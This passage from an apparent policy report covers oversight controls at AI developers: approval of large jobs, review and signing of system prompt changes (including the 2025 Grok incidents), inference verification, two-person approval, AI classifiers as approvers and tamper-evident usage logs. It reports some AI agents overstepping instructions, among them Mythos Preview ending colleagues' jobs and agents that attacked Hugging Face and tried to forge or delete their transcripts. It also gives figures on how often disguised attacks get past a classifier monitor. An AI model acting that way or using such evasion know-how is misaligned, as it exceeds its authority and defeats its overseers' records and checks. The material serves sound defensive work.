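Large clusters often reserve accelerators for particular teams. At Runway, according to Kafonek and Dorsey, jobs in a shared pool can use whatever accelerators the owners leave idle, and a team that needs its own back can interrupt those jobs. In their example, three teams own 152 accelerators in total and use 88, which leaves 64 for the pool. The owner's job typically starts 20 to 30 minutes after the interruption begins.

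Such an arrangement determines whose jobs run first, but the jobs should still need approval, particularly when the owner is an executive. If the hypothetical developer reserved 4,000 accelerators for its chief executive, they would supply 2.9 million accelerator-hours a month, enough for six of the ten-day runs. Treating the reservation as a standing approval would exempt the projects that worry Forethought most.

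In Kueue, administrators attach checks to individual queues, so a new queue for a confidential project has no approval step unless someone adds it. Runway has an automatic test that blocks configuration changes if the reservations would exceed the cluster's physical capacity. A developer could use a similar test to block any queue that lacks the approval check. Leaders may have good reasons to keep a project's purpose secret from most staff. In that case, an approver from outside the project can see the purpose, while a wider group sees how many hours the project uses.

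### Rented capacity

Many developers rent accelerators from cloud providers, and rented hours must count towards the same totals. A project that uses 30,000 hours on the company's own cluster and 40,000 on a rented one has used 70,000 in total, even though usage on each cluster is below the limit.

A rented cluster may also come with weaker rules. The cloud provider Verda supplies a ready-made Kueue queue with its clusters, but according to its documentation, jobs without the queue's label bypass Kueue. The developer has to install its own policy before staff start work. It should also let only a few people open accounts with providers, and have the finance department refuse bills from unregistered accounts.

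The advantage of renting is that the provider keeps a second record, which it needs for billing, of which account used how many machines and for how long. An employee who can alter the developer's own logs normally cannot alter the provider's, so auditors can compare the two. The provider could also set a spending cap that it raises only when two named officers of the developer ask.

The provider's record may not show which employee started a job or what the job was for. It is also less independent when one corporate group owns both the developer and the data centres, as Alphabet does with Google DeepMind and Google's cloud business.

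## Requiring approval for changes to deployed models

One person can edit a deployed chatbot's instructions in a few seconds, and the edit may reach every user the same day. Because such a change doesn't need many accelerators, limits on large computing jobs don't apply to it. The usual safeguard is change review, in which a second person approves each change before it goes live. For AI services, the difficulty is making sure that the review covers everything that affects the model's answers and that nothing unreviewed can run.

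### What can change in a running service

A chatbot consists of a model and several other parts, and staff can change each part separately.

| Part | What it does | A small change with a large effect | What a reviewer can look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Produce the answers | Swapping in a copy with further training | The training record and test results |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | Adding a sentence on a political topic | Old and new text, with sample answers |
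| Safety filters | Block dangerous requests and answers | Raising the score at which a filter blocks | How many test attacks get through at each setting |
| Tool permissions | Determine what the model can read or do | Letting it delete files as well as read them | A list of the new actions |
| Routing | Picks a model version for each request | Sending some users to a helpful-only version | Which users get which version |

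A company that reviews only code would miss most of these changes. For example, a setting kept Anthropic's biological-weapons filters off its contractor platforms for about 11 months.

One line in a system prompt can matter as much as new code because it applies to every request, and its effects are harder to foresee. A badly worded instruction produces fluent answers that are wrong or offensive, rather than the crash or failed test that a coding mistake often causes. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on X, Musk's social network. xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The programmer Simon Willison quotes part of the prompt in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025).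 It told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", which a reviewer could easily have taken for a harmless remark about tone.

### One prompt change, from proposal to rollback

Suppose the invented developer runs a public assistant that answers 50 million messages a day. Its system prompt includes the line "Advise users to see a doctor when they ask about medicines." Users complain that they get this advice even when they ask how to store aspirin, so an engineer proposes a new line: "Answer questions about medicines directly."

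The engineer edits the file in a repository, a shared store that keeps every version of every file, and records the reason for the change and which products it affects. The live service continues to use the old version.

A second person then reviews the edit. Some of the most exact public rules for this step come from Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an open standard for protecting software against tampering. The highest of the four levels in SLSA's *Source* requirements is two-party review, which means two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected part of the repository before it goes in. They can be the submitter and a reviewer, or two reviewers.

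The reviewer must be able to see clearly what will change, in this case by comparing the old and new lines side by side. The reviewer notices that the assistant might now tell someone how many tablets would be fatal, and asks for an exception for dangerous doses. After the engineer adds it, the reviewer has to read the line again, because SLSA requires approval of the final version. An approval also applies only in its own context, so if the engineer wants the same line in a separate assistant for schools, someone has to review it again.

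SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so two people have to review any change that an AI agent writes and submits by itself. The standard allows exceptions for "trusted robots", such as programs that update software components automatically, but only where no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. An agent that takes instructions from one engineer should not qualify, because the engineer can tell it what to write.

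Next, an automated test puts 5,000 stored questions to the assistant, once with each prompt, and compares the answers. The questions have to cover much more than medicine, because an instruction on one subject can affect answers on others. A test of this size still misses rare faults. If the new line causes one harmful answer in every 10,000 messages, the test has only about a 39% chance of producing at least one such answer.

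Once the tests pass, the release system computes a hash of the approved text and signs the hash with a secret key. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Other programs can check the digital signature but cannot produce one without the key. The release system should use the key only after confirming the approval and the test results, and no employee should be able to use it by hand.

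The company then uses the new prompt for 1% of traffic for a day. At the assumed rate, those 500,000 messages would produce about 50 harmful answers, enough for the company to notice if it is looking for them. Releasing the prompt to everyone at once would have caused about 5,000 harmful answers that day. If nothing looks wrong, the company raises the share to 10% and then to 100%.

If harmful answers appear, the engineer on duty restores the old prompt. One person should be able to do this alone, because two people have already approved that version and speed matters. This permission should cover only the most recent approved version, because a year-old prompt also has a valid signature but may lack a protection added later. Restoring old weights takes longer, unless the company keeps the previous model loaded on spare accelerators.

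Weights are also harder to review, because nobody can compare billions of numbers by eye. For files that people cannot read, SLSA recommends showing reviewers something they can understand, such as a verified record of where the file came from. For a new model, reviewers could see the approved training job, its datasets and the test results.

If staff propose 200 changes a month and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 100 hours in total. The 20 approvers also handle access requests and large computing jobs, so each would spend about nine hours a month on approvals, which is manageable.

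### Blocking changes that skip review

If an engineer can also edit the live prompt directly, for instance through an administration page, the review is in effect optional. The service has to block unapproved changes when it starts a program or loads a new prompt.

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes such a block for ordinary software in Borg, the system that runs programs across the company's machines. The block is meant to prevent any employee from reaching user data by acting alone without proper authorization. It works the same way whether the employee is malicious, someone has taken over the employee's account, or the company granted the access by mistake.

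At least one engineer other than the author has to approve most of Google's source code, and a system's owners have to approve changes to it. A locked-down build system, separate from the employees who request builds, then turns the code into a program and issues a signed certificate that lists the source code, the settings and the program's hash. When someone submits the program to run on Borg, Google's system for running programs, Borg's central controller checks it against a policy for that service. Only if the program complies does Borg start it and issue the credentials it needs to request data from other services. The check applies even to staff who otherwise have permission to launch the program.

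Google puts the settings supplied at launch through the same review as code, so the method can also cover system prompts and filter thresholds. Changes to the policy need review too, so nobody can relax the rule without review and then launch the program. At least once a day, the system rechecks running programs and alerts the service's owners if one no longer complies. Staff can override the block in an emergency, but doing so alerts the central security team.

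Google gives no figures for how many unauthorized changes the system has stopped. Some of the system's exceptions would also be risky at a frontier developer. Services without access to sensitive data may have a looser policy, or none. A public chatbot's system prompt may contain nothing sensitive, but it affects what millions of people read, so the policy should also consider a service's influence. Google also considers human review before deployment a poor fit for machine-learning code that researchers revise repeatedly, and it relies on other controls for that code, which it does not describe. Researchers need to try many small variations quickly, so this exception is reasonable as long as no model or prompt can move from research into a public service without a full review.

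A check at launch would also miss many prompt changes, because a service may run for weeks and fetch its prompt from a database every few minutes so that staff can edit it without a restart. In such a service, the program that sends text to the model must verify the signature each time it loads a new prompt, and keep using the last approved version if the signature is missing or wrong. The same applies to filter settings, tool permissions and routing. With these checks, even someone who can edit the database could not give the model an unreviewed instruction.

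### The changes to Grok's prompt in 2025

Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone and that the company reversed it once people pointed it out. He argued that the system was working as it should, because open prompts had let users find the problem. The open prompts did help, but only after one employee had changed Grok's answers to the public.

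A more serious case followed on May 14, when Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, an allegation that the country's government strongly denies. According to Newsday (2025), people who asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service's new name got such replies. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got one when she sent Grok a photo from a dog show. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the answer, because chatbot replies normally vary and Grok's made nearly identical points.

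xAI explained the incident late on May 15, in a statement that VentureBeat reproduced. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time the day before, someone had made an unauthorized modification to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said that its existing code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". VentureBeat noted that the company did not disclose what exactly had changed, who had done it or how the change got past review.

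"Circumvented" implies that staff could reach the live prompt without going through review. A service that refused unsigned prompts would have prevented this, unless the employee could also produce a signature. A daily check like Google's could easily have come too late, since xAI fixed the problem later the same day.

The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could review every change. It also promised further checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

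xAI published the prompts for a while. In July 2025 it changed Grok 4's prompt and shared the details on GitHub, as Willison (2025) reported. In November the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI regularly released the full prompts for its Grok products, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their frontier systems. But the record had gaps. Willison could not find the "politically correct" line anywhere in the history of Grok's published prompts, although xAI had blamed that prompt for the antisemitic posts. He called the company's manual process inadequate and suggested that the public copy should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

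xAI later seems to have stopped updating its published prompts. Its GitHub page showed updates to other repositories in September 2026, but the prompt repository was last updated on November 18, 2025. The prompts probably changed during those ten months, since the Future of Life Institute had counted three updates to the published prompt of a single Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4. By April 2026, Willison (2026) was describing Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the system prompts of its user-facing chat systems.

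Outsiders cannot tell from the published prompts whether xAI kept its promise of stricter review, and the July incident raises some doubt about how much that review covered. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI tracing the fault to an update to an "upstream code path", meaning code that feeds into the bot, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. xAI described a faulty update, not the work of a rogue employee, so the change may well have passed review. If so, the reviewers may not have realised that old code would insert an outdated instruction into the prompt. To catch such a fault, reviewers and tests need the complete text that reaches the model after all the code has run. The monitoring team was also too slow. xAI paused Grok's replies, apparently on the following evening, after the bot had run with the fault for most of a day.

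### Checking which weights produced an answer

A signature on a weights file shows that the file is the approved one when the service loads it. It gives no protection if someone later alters the weights in a machine's memory or sends some requests to a different model. Inference verification addresses this by checking that a model's outputs come from an approved set of weights.

In 2026, Anthropic chose two ambitious security projects, one of which was a way to check its models for unauthorized changes. Its *Previous goals* (2026) explains that very sophisticated attackers might one day modify the models after training, to sabotage the company's work or make the models serve the attackers' own goals. A good check would also work against an employee who tried this. Anthropic first called the technique "provable inference" and planned to sign outputs to tie them to specific weights.

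In an October 19, 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype that runs on production inference (the live service) and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. It had also begun to sign all its internal token traffic. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and signing them makes it possible to detect whether they were altered between one machine and another. The company dropped the name "provable inference" because it suggested too narrow an approach. Anthropic aims for high assurance that the stream of tokens is intact, and says it can achieve this in several ways.

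Signing alone would not reveal a swapped model, since a machine running the wrong weights could still sign its answers. The check also needs some link between an answer and the calculation that produced it. One possible method is to have a separate machine with a trusted copy of the weights repeat a sample of requests, making the same random choices, and compare its answers with the originals. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so the comparison has to tolerate small mismatches, and a model with very small alterations might pass. Anthropic has not said whether it uses this method.

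Suppose the invented developer repeats 1% of its 2 million internal requests a day, or 20,000. If someone diverts 200 requests a day to an altered model, each day's sample has about an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If the person diverts only ten a day, the chance is just under 10%. Sampling would quickly expose a swap that affected all requests, but it could take a long time to catch a change aimed at a few people.

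The only public evidence for Anthropic's system is a short account in which the company reports that signing has caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". This suggests that signing can detect accidental faults in a working service, but does not show whether it would detect deliberate tampering. The company has not published its method, the share of traffic it checks or how often the check would miss swapped weights. It withholds parts of the roadmap from the public, partly to avoid helping attackers, and gives the full version to its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. More convincing evidence would come from an exercise in which trusted staff secretly swapped the weights behind some requests and recorded how long the monitoring team took to notice.

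A check on the live service also fails to cover the outputs of a researcher who loads the weights directly. In February 2026, Anthropic listed a possible pilot in which all interaction with its models, including research and training, would go through APIs, but it selected two other projects.

Checking the weights would probably not have caught either of the unauthorized changes to Grok, since as far as anyone knows only the prompt had changed. A more complete check would also confirm that each answer was produced with the approved prompt, filters, tools and routing.

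Even then, the company would know only that the service was running what its reviewers had approved, and they could have been wrong to approve it. If training had given a model a harmful behavior that the tests missed, every answer would still pass verification because the behavior is in the approved weights. Reviewers can also overlook an obvious fault. The company should keep the test results and the reviewers' reasons with each approval, so that if a change goes wrong it can tell whether the tests missed the problem or the reviewers misjudged it.

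## When a second approver stops errors and misuse

A second approval is useful only if the approver notices what the first person got wrong or tried to hide. The best evidence comes from outside AI, from hospitals, where two nurses often check the same dose, and from laboratory experiments in which players can take bribes. There are also newer figures on how people respond when AI agents ask them for permission.

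### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have required double-checking of medicines for decades, especially for children and for high-risk drugs, but the evidence that it works is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) systematically reviewed 13 studies, ten observational and three randomised. Only three of the 13 were good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 measured the effect of double-checking on harm to patients. Nurses carried out the required check for between 52% and 97% of doses, depending on the study.

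For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses in a children's hospital give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses nearly always did one, but 92.5% of these checks were "primed", meaning that one nurse had shared information that could influence the other. Only 36, or 1%, were independent. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a required double-check, but the uncertainty range was from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the checks may have had no effect.

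The results were better where the check was optional. Nurses chose to double-check about a quarter of those doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. They may have asked for help when something looked odd, or the more careful nurses may have asked more often, and the study cannot separate these effects from that of the check itself. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average.

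Requiring two signatures can lead to primed checks, in which the first person's answer influences the second. In the children's wards described in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, nurses used a quick shared check to satisfy the rule when staff and time were short. One nurse saw little point in rechecking an unchanged dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found similar causes, including interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. They recommend that hospitals define what counts as an independent check and require it mainly in higher-risk situations.

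The evidence for double-checking is stronger in simulations. *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, from the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, collects several. In a 2018 simulation of sepsis care by Douglass and colleagues, a single check caught 9% of dosing errors and a double check caught 33%. For wrong-vial errors, which can be spotted by reading the label rather than working out a dose, the figures were 54% and 100%. White and colleagues found in 2010 that a checklist prompting the second nurse to verify the patient's identity raised detection of wrong-patient errors from 15% to 80%. A developer's approval form should therefore ask the approver specific questions, such as whether the job starts from restricted weights, because a form with only an "approve" button makes it easy to approve a request without checking it properly.

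### How much a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss 30% of bad requests and judge separately, together they miss 30% of 30%, or 9%. If the second copies the first reviewer's decision half the time, the pair misses 30% in those cases and 9% in the rest, or 19.5% overall, which removes half the benefit of the second reviewer.

At the invented developer, staff submit about 5,500 requests a year for access, large jobs and changes to deployed models. If 1% of these should be refused, one reviewer per request would wrongly approve about 17. Two independent reviewers would wrongly approve five, and two reviewers with the copying habit would wrongly approve 11. Adding a second reviewer would also raise each approver's load from about nine hours a month to 18.

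A randomised trial published in 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, can be used to test this model. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked through two-hour simulations with planted errors, sometimes with one nurse checking and sometimes with two checking separately. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and double checks caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, double checks would have caught about 89%. Under the model, this shortfall would occur if the second nurse followed the first 49% of the time, despite the requirement to check separately.

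Among nurses with at least five years' experience, the detection rate rose from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in pairs, close to the 86% expected if the two checks were fully independent. Less experienced nurses caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers saw signs of social loafing, which means that people try less hard when they share a task. The less experienced nurses' detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair.

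A similar effect among engineers could cancel the benefit of a second approver. If two reviewers relax so much that each misses 55% of bad requests, the pair misses about 30% even when they judge independently, which is the same share that one careful reviewer would miss.

The miss rate also depends on who counts as a reviewer. An engineer who makes an honest mistake can still catch it before asking for approval, so the engineer and one approver provide two checks. A malicious requester provides no check, so a rule that needs only the requester and one approver, such as SLSA's two-party code review, leaves a single check against misuse, with a 30% miss rate. Lowering the miss rate to 9% takes two approvers besides the requester.

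### When both reviewers gain from saying yes

Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the two-person rule, which they call the four-eyes principle. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it on 192 people in Munich. One player could send another, the official, a bribe of up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. The official could keep the money and then choose whether to return the favour. Returning it cost the official 4 units, gave the briber 16 and took 24 from the public, represented by other participants or by a donation to Doctors without Borders.

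In some sessions two officials decided together. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. The corrupt deal failed unless they then agreed, so either official could veto it.

Single officials completed 25% of the possible deals. Pairs completed 47% when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. If two officials had each decided independently, with a 25% chance of agreeing, they would have completed about 6%. When the two at first disagreed about returning the favour, they ended up returning it in 73% of cases with full bribes and 53% with split ones, even though the official who objected could have vetoed the deal. Of the 132 statements that officials exchanged, about 12% mentioned the harm to others, and most were about how to earn more in later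 rounds.

Later experiments gave partly similar results. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared China and Germany and found more corruption when groups decided than when individuals did. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put the second person on the briber's side. Adding that person made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the players repeated the game.

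These experiments were games for small sums, and Schikora paired the same people for ten rounds, which helped them build a profitable relationship. An approver at an AI company normally gains nothing by approving a stranger's request. The experiments are more relevant when the approver shares the requester's interest, for example because both work on a project that must launch by Friday. For such requests, the approver should come from outside the project. Schikora's results also suggest that approvers should record a decision before they discuss it, and that requesters should not be able to negotiate after a refusal.

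### Who picks the approver

Suppose two of the hypothetical developer's 20 approvers are colluding and one of them makes a request. If requesters choose their own approver, that person can pick the accomplice every time, and the rule gives no protection against them. If the system picks at random from the other 19, it picks the accomplice about 5% of the time.

If honest approvers miss the problem 30% of the time, the corrupt request gets through about 34% of the time under random assignment, nearly always because an honest approver overlooked it. Requiring two randomly chosen approvers who judge independently cuts this to 11%, because the accomplice can no longer approve the request alone.

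Random assignment works only if the system picks an approver once per request. If it picked a new approver at every resubmission, a requester who tried ten times would have a 42% chance of reaching the accomplice at least once. A resubmitted request should therefore return to the same approver, with any earlier refusal attached.

The pool of approvers must also be large enough. If three are on duty at night and one is corrupt, a random draw has a one in three chance of picking the corrupt one. Requests that need expertise shrink the pool further, since perhaps only four of the 20 approvers can judge a biology request. The company could draw one approver from the specialists and another from everyone else. Rotation breaks up familiar pairs, but a rota that staff can read in advance is weaker than a random draw, because a requester can wait for a friend's shift.

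Rank also matters. Zhao and colleagues cite research suggesting that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's preparation. An approver whose pay or promotion depends on the requester may hesitate too, especially when the requester is an executive.

### Comparing these rules with the SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, draft of March 2026) gives the most ambitious guidance on dual authorization for AI companies. Security Level 5, a term from RAND, means protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. The draft adapts a catalogue of controls from NIST, the American standards institute.

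The draft calls for dual authorization of privileged actions, especially those involving the most sensitive models and the cryptographic keys that protect them. Each company defines which actions are privileged. At least one approver of any operation on weights must be a custodian from the highest of five staff tiers, which has the strictest vetting and monitoring. The company should enforce the rule with a multi-party approval system or with split knowledge, in which each person holds only part of a secret, so neither can act alone. Thiergart and colleagues consider the rule particularly important because private companies cannot vet staff well enough against sophisticated adversaries. Two authorized people must be present at all times in the secure areas that house these systems.

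| Rule | How a developer could apply it | What the SL5 draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judgement | Hide each approver's decision until both have answered | Two approvals, with no rule on how approvers reach them |
| Random assignment | The system draws the approvers after the request arrives | NIST's notes suggest rotating duties, with no random draw |
| Different reporting lines | Exclude the requester's team, manager and subordinates | No rule in this control |
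| Information and time | Specific questions, and a cap on requests per day | No minimum |
| Freedom to refuse | Accept a refusal without debate, and protect the approver from reprisal | No rule in this control |

The gaps are less serious than they look, because Version 0.1 concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves much of the detail on staff to a separate document. A company needs only a week to change how it assigns approvers. Still, a company could follow the draft's dual-authorization control exactly and let every requester choose a friend as the approver.

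Unlike the controls in the table, split knowledge makes acting alone technically impossible. It doesn't improve judgement, because two people can each enter their part of a secret without reading the request. The custodian requirement also shrinks the pool of possible approvers. A company with three custodians gains little from drawing one at random, so it should draw the other approver from a longer list.

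### More requests than people can read

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, since most of the commands were probably safe.

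An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an engineer on a live system, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces such prompts. Even so, 5% is far below the 70% in the error model.

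By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. Many of these rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than concern about danger, but they suggest that people read the plans.

More agents make the problem much worse. If the invented developer runs 20,000 agents and each asks for permission once a day, reading the requests at five minutes each takes about 1,670 hours a day. The 20 approvers have 160 working hours a day between them. Even at 30 seconds per request, they would need about 167.

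The company can reduce the number of requests by having people approve larger pieces of work. An approver could agree to a plan, a computing budget and a list of systems the agent may touch, and the agent would need new approval only to go beyond them. A sandbox, an isolated environment in which mistakes do little damage, removes the need for many other approvals, although Anthropic notes that staff have to configure it for each new capability. Neither measure ensures that an agent follows its instructions, as Mythos Preview failed to do with the evaluation jobs. The company therefore still needs a way to check each action against what the person approved.

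### AI systems as second approvers

Anthropic's auto mode gives that job to a classifier, an AI system that allows or blocks each action. In the experiment it blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. In Anthropic's internal use, it stopped an agent that was about to shut down programs across roughly 2,000 containers and delete training jobs running on hundreds of chips.

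Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged in May and June 2026. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker, because users who choose different modes may do different work and an AI model graded the harm. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with attacks designed to fool it. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

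The experiment also shows that an inattentive person adds little to such a classifier. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Used together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the classifier alone.

These results concern agents that make mistakes or are tricked. An employee who misuses an agent is a different problem, because auto mode checks whether the agent's actions match what the user wants. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, but a user can leave auto mode or run the command by hand. To work as a second approver against insiders, the check would have to enforce company policy regardless of what the user wants, with no way for the user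 to switch it off.

A shared classifier also concentrates risk, because every request meets the same blind spots, whereas those of twenty approvers differ. A corrupt approver sees one request in 19, but someone who can alter the classifier controls the answer to all of them, so changes to its weights or instructions need the same review as changes to a public model. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers can craft inputs to mislead AI code reviewers, and they call reliable detection of such inputs an open research problem. A reviewer that is a copy of the agent's own model may also share the fault that caused the agent to act wrongly, so a model with different training would be a better choice.

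Repeated attempts need a limit too. If each disguised request had an independent 7% chance of passing, there would be a 77% chance that at least one of 20 attempts would succeed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. That is reasonable for a customer whose agent is making mistakes, but a developer guarding against its own staff should send the case to someone other than the user.

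The AI system could sensibly screen all 20,000 daily requests and pass the doubtful ones to people. If it flagged 1%, each of the 20 approvers would read ten a day, which would take about 50 minutes. They should also read a random sample of the requests the system allowed, mixed in with the flagged ones and unlabelled, so that the company can estimate how much the system misses.

For the most serious actions, such as copying weights or changing the approval system itself, an AI system should not replace either human approver. Anthropic still advises human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. The AI system could instead be allowed to block these actions but not approve them. If it missed 11% of bad requests and two independent approvers together missed 9%, only about 1% would get past all three. The true figure would probably be higher, because people and AI systems tend to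 miss some of the same things.

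## Recording use so that tampering shows

Most of the invented developer's 2 million daily requests run without advance approval. If one of them starts a theft or an attack, the company has to work out afterwards who sent it, and the usage log may be the only evidence. Anyone with something to hide has a reason to change the log, and an AI agent might too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, reports that outside investigators documented attempts to forge, edit or delete parts of the transcripts.

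### What an entry has to contain

Suppose a biologist with an eight-hour access grant asks an agent to compare the helpful-only model's answers with published papers, and that agent starts a second one to search the files. The log entry for the second agent might look like this.

| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The biologist's staff number | Nobody answers for the request |
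| Agent and parent session | Search agent, started by the comparison agent in session 4471 | The agent's actions look like the biologist's own |
| Model version | Helpful-only version, with the fingerprint of its system prompt | Investigators cannot tell which safeguards applied |
| Permission | Grant 2291, expiring at 17:00 | A request under an expired grant looks normal |
| Purpose | Virology comparison | A reviewer cannot tell whether the request fits the job |
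| Time | 10:42:07, from a clock that all systems share | Nobody can put events from different systems in order |
| Request and output | A fingerprint of each, and where to find the encrypted text | Someone can substitute a different text later |
| Tools called | Read 12 files, with their names | The log shows that the agent read files, but not which ones |
| Approval | The approver, the time and a fingerprint of the approved request | An approval for one action can cover for another |

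*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes the minimum information that such records must contain. They must identify the agent, with its identity verified, the person or system it acts for, the tool or resource, the requested action and the decision on it. They must also include the time, an identifier shared by related events, the risk assessment behind the decision and any later withdrawal of access. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has since adopted the draft.

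That list omits the model version and the purpose, which a frontier developer needs. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that it also includes the action but not its details, such as the recipient of an email. An agent that emails a file to a colleague and one that emails it to a newspaper could leave identical entries.

Approvals need particular care because an agent often records the approvals for its own actions. In Zhao's made-up teaching example, an agent emails a document to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The agent's log contains the confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching grant, so the email broke the company's policy. Kasselman and colleagues do not accept a click in the agent's own interface as authorization either. The IETF draft *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized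 AI Agent Actions* (2026) goes further by using a signed record to tie the approval to the exact request and to what the agent then sent. Such a record would expose an agent, or an employee, who got approval for one action and carried out another.

Investigators can trace an action back to a person only if every agent passes on the identifier of the original request. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), each record also names who acted and on whose behalf. If the biologist's agent starts three others and each of those starts three more, 13 agents are running. One search for the shared identifier finds everything they did, but without it, an investigator who starts from the biologist's session finds only the first agent.

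Even a complete audit trail does not establish who was at fault. When a researcher told Mythos Preview to end a single job and it ended colleagues' evaluation jobs, a log of the login alone would have implicated the researcher. Recording the instruction as well would have shown that the model went beyond it.

### How much of the content to keep

The company can keep the full text of every exchange, only the metadata (all the fields except the text), or the metadata and a sample of the texts. The figures below assume that a request and its output average 20 kilobytes, or a little over 3,000 words, and that their metadata takes about half a kilobyte.

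| What the log keeps | Usefulness | Storage per year | What a thief would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Investigators can read what happened and search for misuse they had not thought of | About 15 terabytes | Code, passwords, dangerous answers and private remarks |
| Metadata only | Shows who used which model, when and how much | About 0.4 terabytes | Names, projects and working patterns |
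| Metadata and 1% of texts | Shows what typical use looks like | About 0.5 terabytes | The same, with a hundredth of the texts |

The great advantage of logging full text is that investigators can search it later for things nobody thought to look for in advance. Anthropic could search its contractors' 133 million unfiltered exchanges afterwards only because it still had the transcripts. Metadata would have shown how often each contractor used the model, but not whether anyone had asked about weapons. Sampling works well for estimating how often staff stray from their stated purpose, but poorly for investigating a particular person, because a 1% sample keeps an average of only half a request from a 50-request conversation.

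Storing the logs is a minor cost for a company with 20,000 accelerators, although agents that resend a long conversation with every request could multiply it unless the log stores only what is new. Exposure is a bigger problem, because a full log of the helpful-only model's answers on pathogens is nearly as sensitive as access to the model.

It makes sense for the company to keep metadata and fingerprints for every request, and full text for restricted models, where the risk is highest and the volume small. If each of the 200 monthly grants for the helpful-only version allows 2,000 requests, the texts take up at most 8 gigabytes a month. The company could delete the text of ordinary chat and coding requests after a few months, subject to laws on how long it must or may keep such records.

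*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) leaves the model's written reasoning out of the record, partly because it differs between providers, who may forbid customers to log it. These concerns matter little for a developer recording its own models, and the reasoning may help to explain why an agent exceeded its instructions. The developer should store it with the other text, under the same protection.

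### How hashes expose a change

As with an approved prompt, altering a single character of a log entry changes its hash, or fingerprint. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 32-byte hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. The log needs a fixed format, because "10:42" and "10:42:00" mean the same to a person but have different hashes.

Suppose a day's log contains four entries:

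1. An approver gives the biologist the helpful-only version for eight hours.
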